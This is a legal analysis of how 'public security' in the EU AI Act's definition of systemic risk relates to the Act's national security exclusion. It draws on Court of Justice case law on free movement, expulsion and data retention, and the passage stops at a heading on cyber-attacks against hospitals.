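# Public security and the national security exclusion in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk

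## What do the AI Act's systemic-risk definition and its national security exclusion say?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different parts starting to apply on different dates. It binds anyone who puts AI on the EU market, wherever they are based.

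Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. A smaller part concerns the large models on which many AI products run. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by harm to "public security". Article 2(3) leaves national security to the Member States, but the Act does not define the boundary between public security and national security.

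### AI systems and general-purpose AI models

Article 3 of the Act defines both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the GPT model that generates its answers is a component that other companies also build into their own products.

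The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Those levels depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the rules for models depend mainly on capability. Every provider of such a model must produce some documentation, and providers of the most capable models must do a good deal more. A provider is the company or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and brings it to market under its own name, even free of charge.

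The Act's research exemptions in Article 2(6) and 2(8) mention both AI systems and AI models. Its exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes mentions only systems, so it is arguable whether the exclusion covers models.

### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold changes as the technology advances. The same Article defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely event can still be a serious risk if it would harm enough people.

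The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the reach of the models. It can also come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and here the definition lists the interests it protects:

- public health
- safety
- public security
- fundamental rights
- society as a whole

Last, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning it can spread from the model to the many products and services that depend on it.

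The definition lists public security as one of five alternative interests, and a negative effect on any one of them is enough. The effect need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so the definition can apply before an attack happens. Public security is listed separately from "safety", which suggests that the legislature meant the two to differ, though they plainly overlap, since a bomb in a railway station harms both.

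The definition's awkward grammar allows two readings. Read literally, it counts a danger to public security only if that danger also has a significant impact on the Union market. On a looser reading, a risk can qualify through either its market reach or its harm to the listed interests. The choice hardly matters for a large-scale attack, which would disrupt trade anyway, but it could matter for a harm with less effect on trade, such as the theft of state secrets.

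None of the seventy definitions in Article 3 covers "public security" or "national security". "Public security" does appear within the definitions of law enforcement and law enforcement authorities, which include "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security". This suggests a meaning close to police work. Article 1, on the purpose of the Act, names health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but not public security.

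### What a provider of such a model must do

The extra duties apply once a model is classified as having systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 51 classifies a model this way if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). The Commission can adjust that threshold. A provider whose model qualifies must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

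Once the model is in the class, Article 55 obliges its provider to do four things:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
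- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Public security plays little part in classification, which depends on capability and computing power. It matters afterwards, when the provider has to decide which risks to assess and mitigate. If the term "public security" covers the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon, the provider must assess and mitigate that danger. If it does not, the danger may still fall under safety or public health, since weapons injure people. The meaning of the term therefore matters most in practice when a threat targets the State and its institutions without physically hurting anyone.

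Incident reporting uses a different list, which does not include public security. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attempted attack that the police stop in time could be strong evidence of a systemic risk without being a serious incident under this definition.

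Providers can use an approved code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The main one is the 2025 Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. Such codes have limited legal force, and following one does not create a presumption that the provider complies.

The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office mean the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is not a separate agency. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. The maximum fine is 3%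 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced a new Article 75(1). Under this article, when an AI system runs on its provider's own general-purpose model, the AI Office alone supervises that provider. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and systems that law enforcement authorities provide. The AI Office therefore now usually supervises both the model and the chatbot built on it when one company makes both.

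### The exclusion in Article 2(3)

The first subparagraph of Article 2(3) begins by excluding "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act. This adds little, because the EU has only the powers the Treaties confer on it, and a regulation could not extend them.

The same sentence then provides that the Act shall not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", meaning their legal powers to act. This protection applies whatever type of body a State entrusts with the task, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is in the same position as the service itself. The statement concerns the powers of States and does not mention AI systems, models or any other product.

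The second subparagraph excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". "In so far" means that the same system can be outside the Act for one use and inside it for another. "Exclusively" means that a provider with a defence customer among many civilian ones is still subject to the Act.

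The exclusion depends on the purpose of the sale or use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a plain-language guide to the Act, describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for such purposes, which is not quite the law's wording. If an army uses an ordinary commercial translation tool only for military work, the exclusion covers that use, even though the tool was not designed for the military.

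The third subparagraph covers systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU. The Act can still apply to such systems when their output is used in the EU, but not if that use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, the Act would not apply to a system in a third country that analyses satellite images if the only European user of the results is a defence ministry using them for defence.

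Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the wording on exclusively military, defence and national security purposes in the final stages of their talks, according to a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. The post also says that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, both in interpretation and in practice.

Neither provision has changed since 2024. The only amending law of 2026 that might have affected them is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July. It replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13. It also changed Article 3 by revising the definition of "safety component" and adding two definitions of company sizes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article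 2(3) unchanged. The Omnibus also did not change Articles 51 to 55, on classification and the duties of model providers.

### The Treaty provisions

The Act is secondary law, so it has to fit within the EU's two founding Treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Eight of their provisions bear on this subject:

- **Article 4(2) TEU:** the Union must respect the essential functions of the State, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".
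- **Article 36 TFEU:** Member States may restrict trade in goods on grounds that include public security.
- **Article 45 TFEU:** workers may move freely between Member States, subject to limits on grounds of public policy, public security or public health.
- **Article 52 TFEU:** the same three grounds allow special treatment of foreign nationals who set up in business.
- **Article 65 TFEU:** Member States may restrict movements of capital on grounds of public policy or public security.
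- **Article 114 TFEU:** the EU may harmonise national laws in order to build the internal market; this is the Act's main legal basis, alongside Article 16 on data protection.
- **Article 346 TFEU:** a Member State may withhold information, and take measures on the production of and trade in arms, where it considers this necessary for its essential security interests.
- **Article 347 TFEU:** Member States must consult each other when one of them takes emergency measures, for example in war or serious internal disturbances, that could disturb the internal market.

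The four provisions on free movement refer to "public security", Article 4(2) TEU to "national security", and Article 346 to "the essential interests of its security". Daniel Thym, a professor of law at the University of Konstanz, notes that the Court of Justice has treated Articles 36, 45, 52, 65, 346 and 347 as comparable derogations, meaning permitted departures from the ordinary rules, and that a State which invokes one must prove its reasons. All six allow a State to depart from EU rules for reasons of security, whereas Article 3(65) of the AI Act treats security as a reason for the EU to impose rules on a company.

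### The puzzle in one example

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose model to the public through a website. Its capabilities match those of the best models in the world, and testing shows that it could guide a terrorist group through making a nerve agent. The defence ministry of a Member State also buys access to the model and uses it to plan military supplies.

The danger looks like a foreseeable negative effect on public security, which Article 55 would oblige the company to assess and mitigate. But protecting the population from a terrorist attack with a chemical weapon is also clearly a national security task, for which each Member State has sole responsibility. If the two categories exclude each other, the company's most serious risk might fall outside the Act. If they overlap, the EU can require the company to make its model safer while the Member States keep their own powers to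 prevent the attack.

Under its contract, the ministry uses the model only for military purposes, but the public uses the same model for everything else, so the model as a whole does not serve "exclusively" military purposes. The company would still want to know whether its duties change for a version it supplies only to the ministry, and whether an exclusion written for AI systems can help the provider of a model.

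The definition's meaning depends largely on what "public security" already meant when the legislature included it. The phrase had by then been used in free-movement law for decades, and the Court of Justice had interpreted it there as covering both a State's internal and external security.

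## What does "public security" mean in the case law of the Court of Justice?

The Court of Justice has developed the meaning of "public security" case by case. Typically, a Member State restricts the movement of goods, money or people, someone harmed by the restriction challenges it in a national court, and that court asks the Court of Justice what EU law allows. The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to apply it to the facts. Many of its judgments therefore establish what can count as a matter of public security, but not whether the State was right to invoke it.

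### Oil supplies

The leading early case, *Campus Oil* (1984), concerned fuel supply rather than defence or crime. Ireland had a single oil refinery, which the State owned. A 1982 order required importers of petroleum products to buy part of their supplies from it at a fixed price. That share could reach 35%, according to the questions the Irish court sent to the Court of Justice. The order restricted imports from other Member States. Ireland defended it on grounds of public security, arguing that without a refinery of its own, the country could not be sure of having fuel in a crisis.

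The Court accepted that the exception could cover such a rule. Its reason, quoted by Koutrakos in *Public Security Exceptions and EU Free Movement Law*, was that petroleum products are "of fundamental importance for a country's existence". A State's institutions, its essential public services and even the survival of its inhabitants depend on them. The danger was a shortage that no enemy had caused, and it counted as a matter of public security because of the harm it would do to the State and its people.

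A Member State cannot restrict trade to protect an interest that EU law already protects adequately. EU legislation on oil shortages already existed, but the Court found that it gave no unconditional guarantee of a minimum supply, so Ireland could still act for itself. Ireland could not go further than it needed to, so the compulsory purchases could not exceed the country's minimum requirements, or the amount the refinery had to produce to stay ready for a crisis and process the crude oil it had under long-term contract.

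Writers on the subject still start from this judgment. Huhta's *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law*, for example, starts there and traces how the Court has treated energy security since.

### Equipment and chemicals that could serve a foreign army

In three cases from the 1990s, the Court brought military technology into the concept of public security. These cases are the closest precedents for AI capabilities that could help someone build a weapon, because the goods involved had ordinary industrial uses and the danger lay in what a foreign buyer might do with them.

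Aimé Richardt ran a French company that had agreed to supply a Moscow purchasing agency with a unit for making bubble-memory circuits, a type of computer memory. The unit included a machine the company had imported from the United States. Richardt completed the export formalities in France, but Aeroflot cancelled the flight from Paris, so Air France sent the goods by lorry to Luxembourg airport. Customs officers there seized the machine in May 1985. Luxembourg required a special licence for the transit of strategic goods to the Soviet Union, and its authorities believed the paperwork disguised what the machine was.

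In *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), the Court of Justice held that public security, in what is now Article 36 TFEU, "covers both a Member State's internal security and its external security", and that the movement of goods with strategic uses may affect it. The case concerned a machine that was in Luxembourg only because a flight had been cancelled. Richardt argued that the standard transit document, valid throughout the Community, was enough. The Court held that Luxembourg could invoke its own public security to check the machine and require its own licence as well.

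*Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), a Court of Justice case, concerned an export to Libya. Werner, a German manufacturer, had installed a repair shop with a foundry there between 1979 and 1982. In 1991 it applied for a licence to export a vacuum-induction oven, which melts and casts metal. In September of that year, the German government added such ovens to its licensing list where the buyer or destination was Libya. It wanted to keep the equipment out of Libya's missile programme, and the authorities refused Werner the licence.

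The Frankfurt court that heard Werner's challenge doubted whether the case was really about security, because the export office's arguments seemed to concern Germany's reputation more. The Court of Justice replied that foreign policy and security policy are hard to separate, and that one State's security is closely linked to that of the international community. A risk of serious disturbance to foreign relations, or to the peaceful coexistence of nations, may therefore affect a Member State's own security.

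The Court decided *Criminal proceedings against Peter Leifer, Reinhold Otto Krauskopf and Otto Holzer* (1995) on the same day. German prosecutors had charged the three men with supplying Iraq with industrial plant, parts of plant and chemical products between 1984 and 1988 without the necessary export licences. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that period. In one of its questions, the German court mentioned phosphorus oxychloride, an industrial chemical that can also be used to make nerve agents.

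Leifer argued that Germany could restrict such exports only to protect its own security, not merely to avoid harm to its foreign relations. In *Leifer* the Court rejected this argument for the same reasons as in *Werner*. It also noted in both judgments that nobody disputed that exporting goods with military uses to a country at war may affect a Member State's public security.

*Leifer* also allows the authorities to require an exporter to show that goods are for civil use when the export threatens public security. They may refuse a licence because the goods are "objectively suitable for military use", given circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country. A State can therefore block a sale without proving that the buyer intends to make a weapon. It may also prosecute those who export without a licence, provided that the penalties are proportionate.

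The Court accepted Germany's security argument in both 1995 cases, but did not let Germany treat the matter as purely national. Export controls on dual-use goods belong to the EU's common trade policy, even when their purpose is foreign policy or security. A Member State cannot remove a measure from that policy by citing its own security needs. Germany could restrict the exports only because an EU regulation expressly allowed export restrictions on grounds of public security.

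The Court gave "public security" the same meaning in the export regulation as in the Treaty, because a narrower meaning would have let Member States restrict trade with each other more than trade with the rest of the world. That argument depends on how the two sets of trade rules fit together, so it does not by itself settle what the phrase means in a law on AI.

By the time of these judgments, the European Union had adopted its own licensing system for dual-use goods in Regulation 3381/94, which later regulations have replaced. Member States kept the right to impose their own controls to safeguard public policy or public security. *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods* (Koutrakos, 2000) describes the system's "catch-all" clause, which could require a licence even for unlisted goods if they might help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles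 to deliver them.

By the mid-1990s, public security therefore covered equipment and ingredients for weapons. But none of the three cases concerned an attack on the population of the State that invoked public security. Luxembourg wanted to control strategic goods on their way to the Soviet Union, and Germany's stated fears in the other two cases were largely about its foreign relations and peace between other countries.

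### Armed forces and military land

The next group of cases concerned the armed forces themselves. Three of them were about equality between men and women rather than free movement.

In *Sirdar* (1999) the Court allowed Britain to exclude women from the Royal Marines because the Marines were a small force in which everyone, whatever their speciality, had to be ready to fight as a front-line commando. Koutrakos quotes a sceptical scholar, Evelyn Ellis, who asked why a woman could be a chef but not a commando. In *Kreil* (2000) the Court rejected a much broader German rule, which kept women out of almost all of the armed forces by confining them to the medical and military-music services.

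In both cases the Court accepted that Member States organise their armed forces to ensure their internal and external security, but not that everything they do for that purpose lies outside EU law. It reasoned in *Sirdar* that a general exception for all public security measures might impair the binding nature of EU law and its uniform application. The Treaty provides for exceptions in specific cases, and a State has to bring itself within one of them.

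*Dory* (2003) shows the limit of this reasoning. A German man objected that compulsory military service applied only to men and delayed their careers. The Court held that conscription was a choice about how to organise the country's defence, and that EU law did not apply to that choice. A State must therefore respect equal treatment when it decides who may join its army, but EU law does not govern whether it has conscription.

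A case decided between *Kreil* and *Dory* concerned a restriction on foreigners buying property. In January 1998 two Germans bought properties at Barano d'Ischia, in a part of Italy that the government had designated as militarily important. Foreign buyers there needed permission from the prefect, the State's representative in the province, but Italians did not. The two Germans had not applied for it, so the registrar refused to record the sale. Alfredo Albore, the notary who had handled the purchase, challenged the refusal in court.

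In *Alfredo Albore* (2000), Italy gave the Court of Justice no justification for its rule discriminating between buyers, so the Court inferred from the rule's purpose that it concerned public security. The Court held that a "mere reference to the requirements of defence of the national territory" could not justify the discrimination. Italy would have to show, for each area, that treating buyers equally would expose its military interests to "real, specific and serious risks" that no milder procedure could deal with. Military interests could therefore fall within public security, but only if the State had evidence of a risk to them.

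### The list in Tsakouridis

The Court brought these cases together in 2010, in its judgment on Panagiotis Tsakouridis, a Greek national who had spent most of his life in Germany. In 2007 a Stuttgart court had sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for dealing in large quantities of drugs as part of an organised group. The authorities then moved to expel him to Greece.

EU citizens have protection against expulsion under Directive 2004/38, and it grows with the time they have spent in the country:

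- In general, a State may expel an EU citizen on grounds of public policy or public security.
- Once the citizen has a right of permanent residence, normally after five years, the State needs "serious grounds" of public policy or public security.
- After ten years it needs "imperative grounds of public security", and public policy is no longer enough.

The first German court to hear the case annulled the decision against Tsakouridis. It held that public security covered only the internal and external security of the State. In its view, a drug dealer might threaten public policy, but not the existence of the State and its institutions or the survival of the population. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice whether the concept was that narrow.

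The Court of Justice, in *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010), began its answer in paragraph 43 by repeating that public security covers both internal and external security. Paragraph 44 then lists the threats that may affect it:

- a threat to the functioning of institutions and essential public services, which comes from *Campus Oil*;
- a threat to the survival of the population, also from *Campus Oil*;
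- the risk of a serious disturbance to foreign relations, from *Werner*;
- the risk of a serious disturbance to the peaceful coexistence of nations, also from *Werner*;
- a risk to military interests, from *Albore*.

These threats "may affect" public security, so a State that invokes one must still show that it is real. A disturbance to foreign relations or peaceful coexistence must be serious, which excludes ordinary diplomatic friction. Several of these threats could equally appear in a description of national security, a term that the Court interpreted separately in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020).

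The list is also open-ended. In paragraph 45 the Court held that the fight against organised drug trafficking is not necessarily excluded from public security just because it is not on the list. It explained in the next two paragraphs that drug gangs have impressive economic and operational resources and often work across borders. EU legislation already described their trade as a threat to the health and safety of citizens and to the stability and security of the Member States. The Court concluded that such trafficking, if intense enough, could directly endanger the "calm and physical security" of all or a large part of the population.

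Everything in paragraph 44 except the survival of the population concerns the State, its services, its forces or its relations with other countries. Paragraph 47 widened the concept, so that a danger to a large part of the population can also qualify, even if state institutions keep working. The Court did not say how many people make up "a large part" or how intense the danger has to be. It left the German court to decide whether Tsakouridis's conduct met that standard.

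### Public policy and public security

The German court in *Tsakouridis* had relied on a real distinction between public policy and public security. "Public policy", the usual English translation of the French *ordre public*, refers to the basic rules and interests of a society, including those that criminal law protects. Public security is a narrower ground, because most crimes disturb public order to some degree but few endanger the State or the population at large.

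The Court distinguished public policy from public security in its answer. It held that organised drug dealing is covered by "serious grounds of public policy or public security", the test for expelling permanent residents. It held only that such dealing can qualify as "imperative grounds of public security", the test for expelling people with ten years' residence. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk names public security but not public policy, so the distinction could matter there too.

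Eighteen months later, the Court made that distinction much harder to draw. Mr I., an Italian who had lived in Germany since 1987, was serving seven and a half years in prison for sexually abusing and raping his former partner's daughter, starting when she was eight. He had acted alone, and his crimes posed no threat to any institution. The German court asked whether imperative grounds of public security covered only threats to such things as the State's existence, the population's survival or foreign relations.

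In *P. I. v Oberbürgermeisterin der Stadt Remscheid* (2012), the Court of Justice held that imperative grounds of public security could also cover certain serious crimes. It started from Article 83(1) TFEU, which lists the areas of serious cross-border crime on which the EU may legislate. These include the sexual exploitation of children, terrorism, illicit arms trafficking and computer crime, as the Court's press release, *Criminal offences covered by the concept of "particularly serious crime" may justify* (2012), sets out. A Member State may regard such crimes as a particularly serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, one that might directly threaten "the calm and physical security of the population". The way the offender committed the particular offences must also have been especially serious.

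The Court took the phrase about calm and physical security from *Tsakouridis* but left out the words "as a whole or a large part of it". Without them, the difference between a crime against one person and a threat to public security is much less clear.

Advocate General Yves Bot had advised the Court against this approach. He noted that Mr I. had committed his crimes within a family and belonged to no network, and argued that a crime can be abhorrent without endangering society at large. Bot treated the abuse as a serious disturbance of public policy, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Schlussanträge des Generalanwalts in der Rechtssache C-348/09* (2012). He thought the expulsion could be allowed on another ground, because a man who had hidden such crimes through threats might lose the protection that long residence would otherwise give him.

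Several scholars criticised the judgment as too broad, and some argued that it undermined the protection the Directive was meant to give. Azoulai and Coutts (2013), in *Restricting Union citizens' residence on grounds of public security*, wrote of a "socialization" of the concept of public security, a term Koutrakos repeats. The editorial *The passion for security in European societies* describes a similar tendency in public life generally, where a widespread sense of threat becomes "a pressing demand for security".

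Koutrakos calls the blurring of public policy and public security "troubling". He also finds it curious that, under the Court's reasoning, the EU's power to legislate on a crime gives a Member State more room to depart from EU law when it deals with that crime. Still, he does not think the judgment stops expulsion after ten years from being exceptional, because a State must meet so many other conditions before it can expel anyone.

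One reason to be careful with *P.I.* outside expulsion cases is that the Directive refers to imperative grounds of public security "as defined by Member States". The Court relied on those words, which gave national authorities more latitude than a plain reference to public security would have. On the other hand, "imperative grounds" is a stricter standard than ordinary public security, so a crime that can meet it can hardly fall outside public security. This makes little difference for terrorism or arms trafficking, which few people would doubt are matters of public security. The uncertainty concerns grave crimes with few victims and no effect on the State.

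### What a State has to show

Public security is a wide concept, but Member States' discretion to invoke it is limited because the Court reads every derogation strictly. In *Richardt* it explained that Article 36 does not reserve any subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of the Member States, and only allows national law to depart from free movement as far as is justified. States still have considerable freedom. The Court accepted in *P.I.* that EU law imposes no uniform scale of values, and that the needs of public security can differ between States and over time. But a State cannot determine the scope of the term on its own, without any control by the EU institutions.

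Under Directive 2004/38, a person's own conduct must represent a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to one of the fundamental interests of society. A past conviction is not enough by itself, and a State cannot expel someone just to deter others. The Court added in *P.I.* that the person must generally have a propensity to act in the same way again.

This wording fits individuals. For goods and capital, which have no personal conduct, the Court looks at the risk that a transaction creates. In *Albore* that meant specific evidence about each military area, and in *Leifer* it meant the nature of the goods and the situation in the destination country. The core of the test is the same for capital, however. In *Église de Scientologie* (2000) the Court again required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

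That case also shows that a State must make its rules clear. France required prior authorisation for foreign investments that threatened public policy or public security, but described them only in those general terms. The Court of Justice held that EU law precluded such a system because investors could not tell which specific circumstances required authorisation.

Even a genuine threat justifies only proportionate measures, which must be suitable for their aim and no more restrictive than necessary to achieve it. In *Richardt*, for example, Luxembourg could require a licence, but confiscating the machine might be disproportionate if sending it back to France would be enough. The national court had to consider the nature of the goods, the circumstances of the breach and whether the trader had acted in good faith.

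In *Tsakouridis*, the Court set out a longer list of considerations for expulsions, including the seriousness of the offence, the person's part in it, the risk of reoffending, how long ago the offence happened, and the person's family and social ties. German law treated a five-year sentence as a threshold for imperative grounds of public security, but a court could not order expulsion based on the sentence alone. Koutrakos describes a 2012 case in which the Court of Appeal in England relied heavily on *Tsakouridis* and held that a serious violent offence punished with an eight-year sentence, together with other offences, did not amount to imperative grounds of public security.

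Finally, a state cannot invoke public security to pursue purely economic aims. The Irish order in *Campus Oil* came close to this limit because it also kept a refinery in business. The Court accepted the public security justification because a guaranteed minimum supply of fuel is more than an economic matter when a country's existence depends on it. Greece later lost with a similar argument. It required companies that sold petroleum products to hold emergency stocks, but let them transfer this duty to a refinery in Greece if they had bought products from that refinery in the previous year.

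In *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (2001), the Court found that public security did not justify letting companies store fuel at Greek refineries only if they also bought fuel from them. The condition protected an economic interest, and the refineries could have stored the fuel just as well if the companies had bought it elsewhere. Greece had a genuine interest in emergency stocks, but it failed to show that making companies buy from Greek refineries helped protect those stocks.

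## How does EU law tell public security from national security?

The free-movement cases rarely required the Court of Justice to distinguish public security from national security. The Treaty articles on free movement mention only public security, so States had to rely on that term even in disputes about missiles or military zones. The Court did have to distinguish the two in disputes about phone and internet records, because the law on those records mentions both.

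That law is Directive 2002/58, the ePrivacy Directive, which makes electronic communications confidential. Article 15(1) lets Member States restrict this confidentiality to safeguard "national security (i.e. State security), defence, public security", and to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime. The Court treats the list as exhaustive. A State that orders telecoms companies to keep records must therefore show which of these aims the order serves, and the aim determines how much the State may demand.

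### The definition in La Quadrature du Net

The disputes concerned traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the communication. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that a State could not make companies keep such data on everyone in order to fight serious crime. Courts in several countries then asked whether this ruling deprived governments of a tool they needed against terrorism. One was the French Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which was hearing campaign groups' challenge to French surveillance law. It pointed to "serious and persistent threats to national security".

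The Court described what national security covers in paragraph 135 of *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security is the sole responsibility of each Member State. The Court explained this responsibility by the need to protect the State's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. States protect these by preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise the "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures of a country", particularly those that directly threaten "society, the population or the State itself". The Court gave terrorism as its only example.

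The word "activities" in this definition of national security implies that someone is acting. The fuel shortage in *Campus Oil* counted as a matter of public security, but it would fit the definition less easily because no enemy had caused it.

In paragraph 136 the Court held that national security is more important than the other aims in Article 15(1), including public security. Threats to national security differ "by their nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security.

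Under paragraph 137, a State may therefore order companies to keep traffic and location data on all their users for a limited time, if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" to believe it faces a serious threat to national security. The threat must be genuine, and either present or foreseeable. Normally, the people whose data a company keeps must have some connection to the danger the State wants to avert. The Court held that a threat to national security can itself establish that connection, even for people who have nothing to do with the threat. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

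### The ranking of security aims

The Court ranked the aims in Article 15(1) because it applies a test of proportionality: the more seriously a measure intrudes on privacy, the more important its aim has to be. The ranking has three levels:

- **National security:** a State facing a serious threat may have companies keep traffic and location data on everyone for a limited period.
- **Serious crime and serious threats to public security:** the State may have companies keep such data only for selected groups of people or places, or freeze existing records quickly for an investigation. It may also have them keep the IP addresses that identify the source of each internet connection.
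- **Ordinary crime and lesser threats to public security:** the State may have companies keep information about their users' civil identity.

Public security appears on two levels, depending on how serious the threat is. Measures available at a lower level are also available at the levels above it.

The Court confirmed the ranking in a 2023 Lithuanian case, which *Public Security and Public Order in EU Law* (Groussot and Petursson, 2024) discusses at length. A Lithuanian law let investigators use retained data to investigate corruption-related misconduct in office as well as serious crime. The Court did not allow the data to be used in the misconduct cases, because investigating such misconduct ranks below the aims that could justify keeping the data.

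The ranking determines how far a State may intrude on people's rights, not whether the EU or the Member States have the power to legislate against a particular danger.

### Why murder is not a threat to national security

An Irish murder case tested the boundary between the top two levels. In March 2015 an Irish court sentenced G.D. to life imprisonment for killing a woman. The evidence included traffic and location data from phone calls, which a 2011 Act required companies to keep on all their customers for two years. G.D. argued that the Act breached EU law. Ireland's Supreme Court thought that only general retention would work against some serious crimes, because the authorities often have no reason to suspect anyone beforehand.

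At the hearing in Luxembourg, the European Commission suggested a compromise: treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2021), in *G.D. v The Commissioner of the Garda Síochána*, advised against it. He argued that creating a category between national security and public security would be a matter for the legislature, and that the discussion at the hearing had shown how hard it was to decide which offences would belong there. The new category would also blur the one ground that could justify keeping everyone's data.

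The Court agreed in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), holding that criminal behaviour, "even of a particularly serious nature", cannot be treated like a threat to national security. Such a threat must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, which presupposes "sufficiently concrete circumstances". It differs from the "general and permanent risk" of disturbances to public security or of serious crimes in its nature, its seriousness and its specific circumstances. The Court added the reference to circumstances and the word "permanent" to what it had written in 2020.

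Adding "permanent" matters because the risk of murder never goes away. If that risk were enough, a State could renew its order indefinitely, and keeping everyone's data would become normal, when the Court insisted that it must remain the exception. The Court also held that lawfully keeping data for national security has no bearing on whether the State may order the same data kept to fight serious crime.

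Under *G.D.*, an offence is not a national security matter merely because it is very grave. Some crimes do threaten national security, and the Court itself gives terrorism as an example. *G.D.* limits the effect of *P.I.*, the 2012 expulsion case in which the Court accepted that one man's sexual abuse of a child could be a matter of public security. That broad reading of public security does not extend to national security.

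### The two definitions side by side

The EU legislature has adopted the *Tsakouridis* list of threats to public security in at least one later law. Recital 19 of Regulation 2018/1807, on the free flow of non-personal data, repeats the list almost word for word (Vogiatzoglou 2024, *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The table compares that list, and the rest of the case law on public security, with the definition of national security.

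| | Public security | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | *Tsakouridis*, paragraphs 43 to 47; Regulation 2018/1807, recital 19 | *La Quadrature du Net*, paragraphs 135 to 137; *G.D.*, paragraphs 61 to 63 |
| State institutions | Functioning of institutions and essential public services | Essential functions of the State; constitutional and political structures |
| Population | Its survival; the calm and physical security of all or a large part of it | Direct threats to the population |
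| Society | A fundamental interest of society | Fundamental interests of society; social structures |
| Economy | Supplies on which the country's existence depends, but no purely economic aim | Fundamental economic structures |
| Foreign relations | Serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations | Not mentioned |
| Armed forces | Military interests | Not mentioned |
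| Examples from the cases | Fuel shortages, exports of weapons-related equipment, organised drug trafficking | Terrorism |
| Seriousness | Genuine and sufficiently serious threat | Capable of seriously destabilising the country's structures |
| Timing | Usually a present or specific risk | Present or foreseeable, with concrete circumstances |

Both definitions cover the protection of the institutions of the State, the population and the fundamental interests of society. Only the public security definition mentions foreign relations and the armed forces, although most people would regard them as central to national security. This is most likely because neither definition is a complete list. The ePrivacy Directive also names defence separately, so the Court had no need to mention the armed forces when it defined national security under that Directive.

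Vogiatzoglou concludes that the two concepts cover the same interests and types of threat, but differ in severity and timing. In her account, national security is at stake when a grave threat is under way or can be foreseen, and public security when the threat is "general and permanent". Her description of public security goes too far. The general and permanent risk in *G.D.* is the background danger that every State lives with, rather than what defines public security. The expulsion rules require a present threat, and *Albore* requires a specific one. Threats to public security can therefore be as immediate as threats to national security.

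That leaves the seriousness of the threat and its "nature". The Court did not explain "nature" separately in either data-retention judgment, so the best guide is paragraph 135's description of activities that could destabilise a country. Groussot and Petursson write that the distinction is "not always clear-cut", which seems right, particularly for large attacks by criminals.

### A cyber-attack on hospitals

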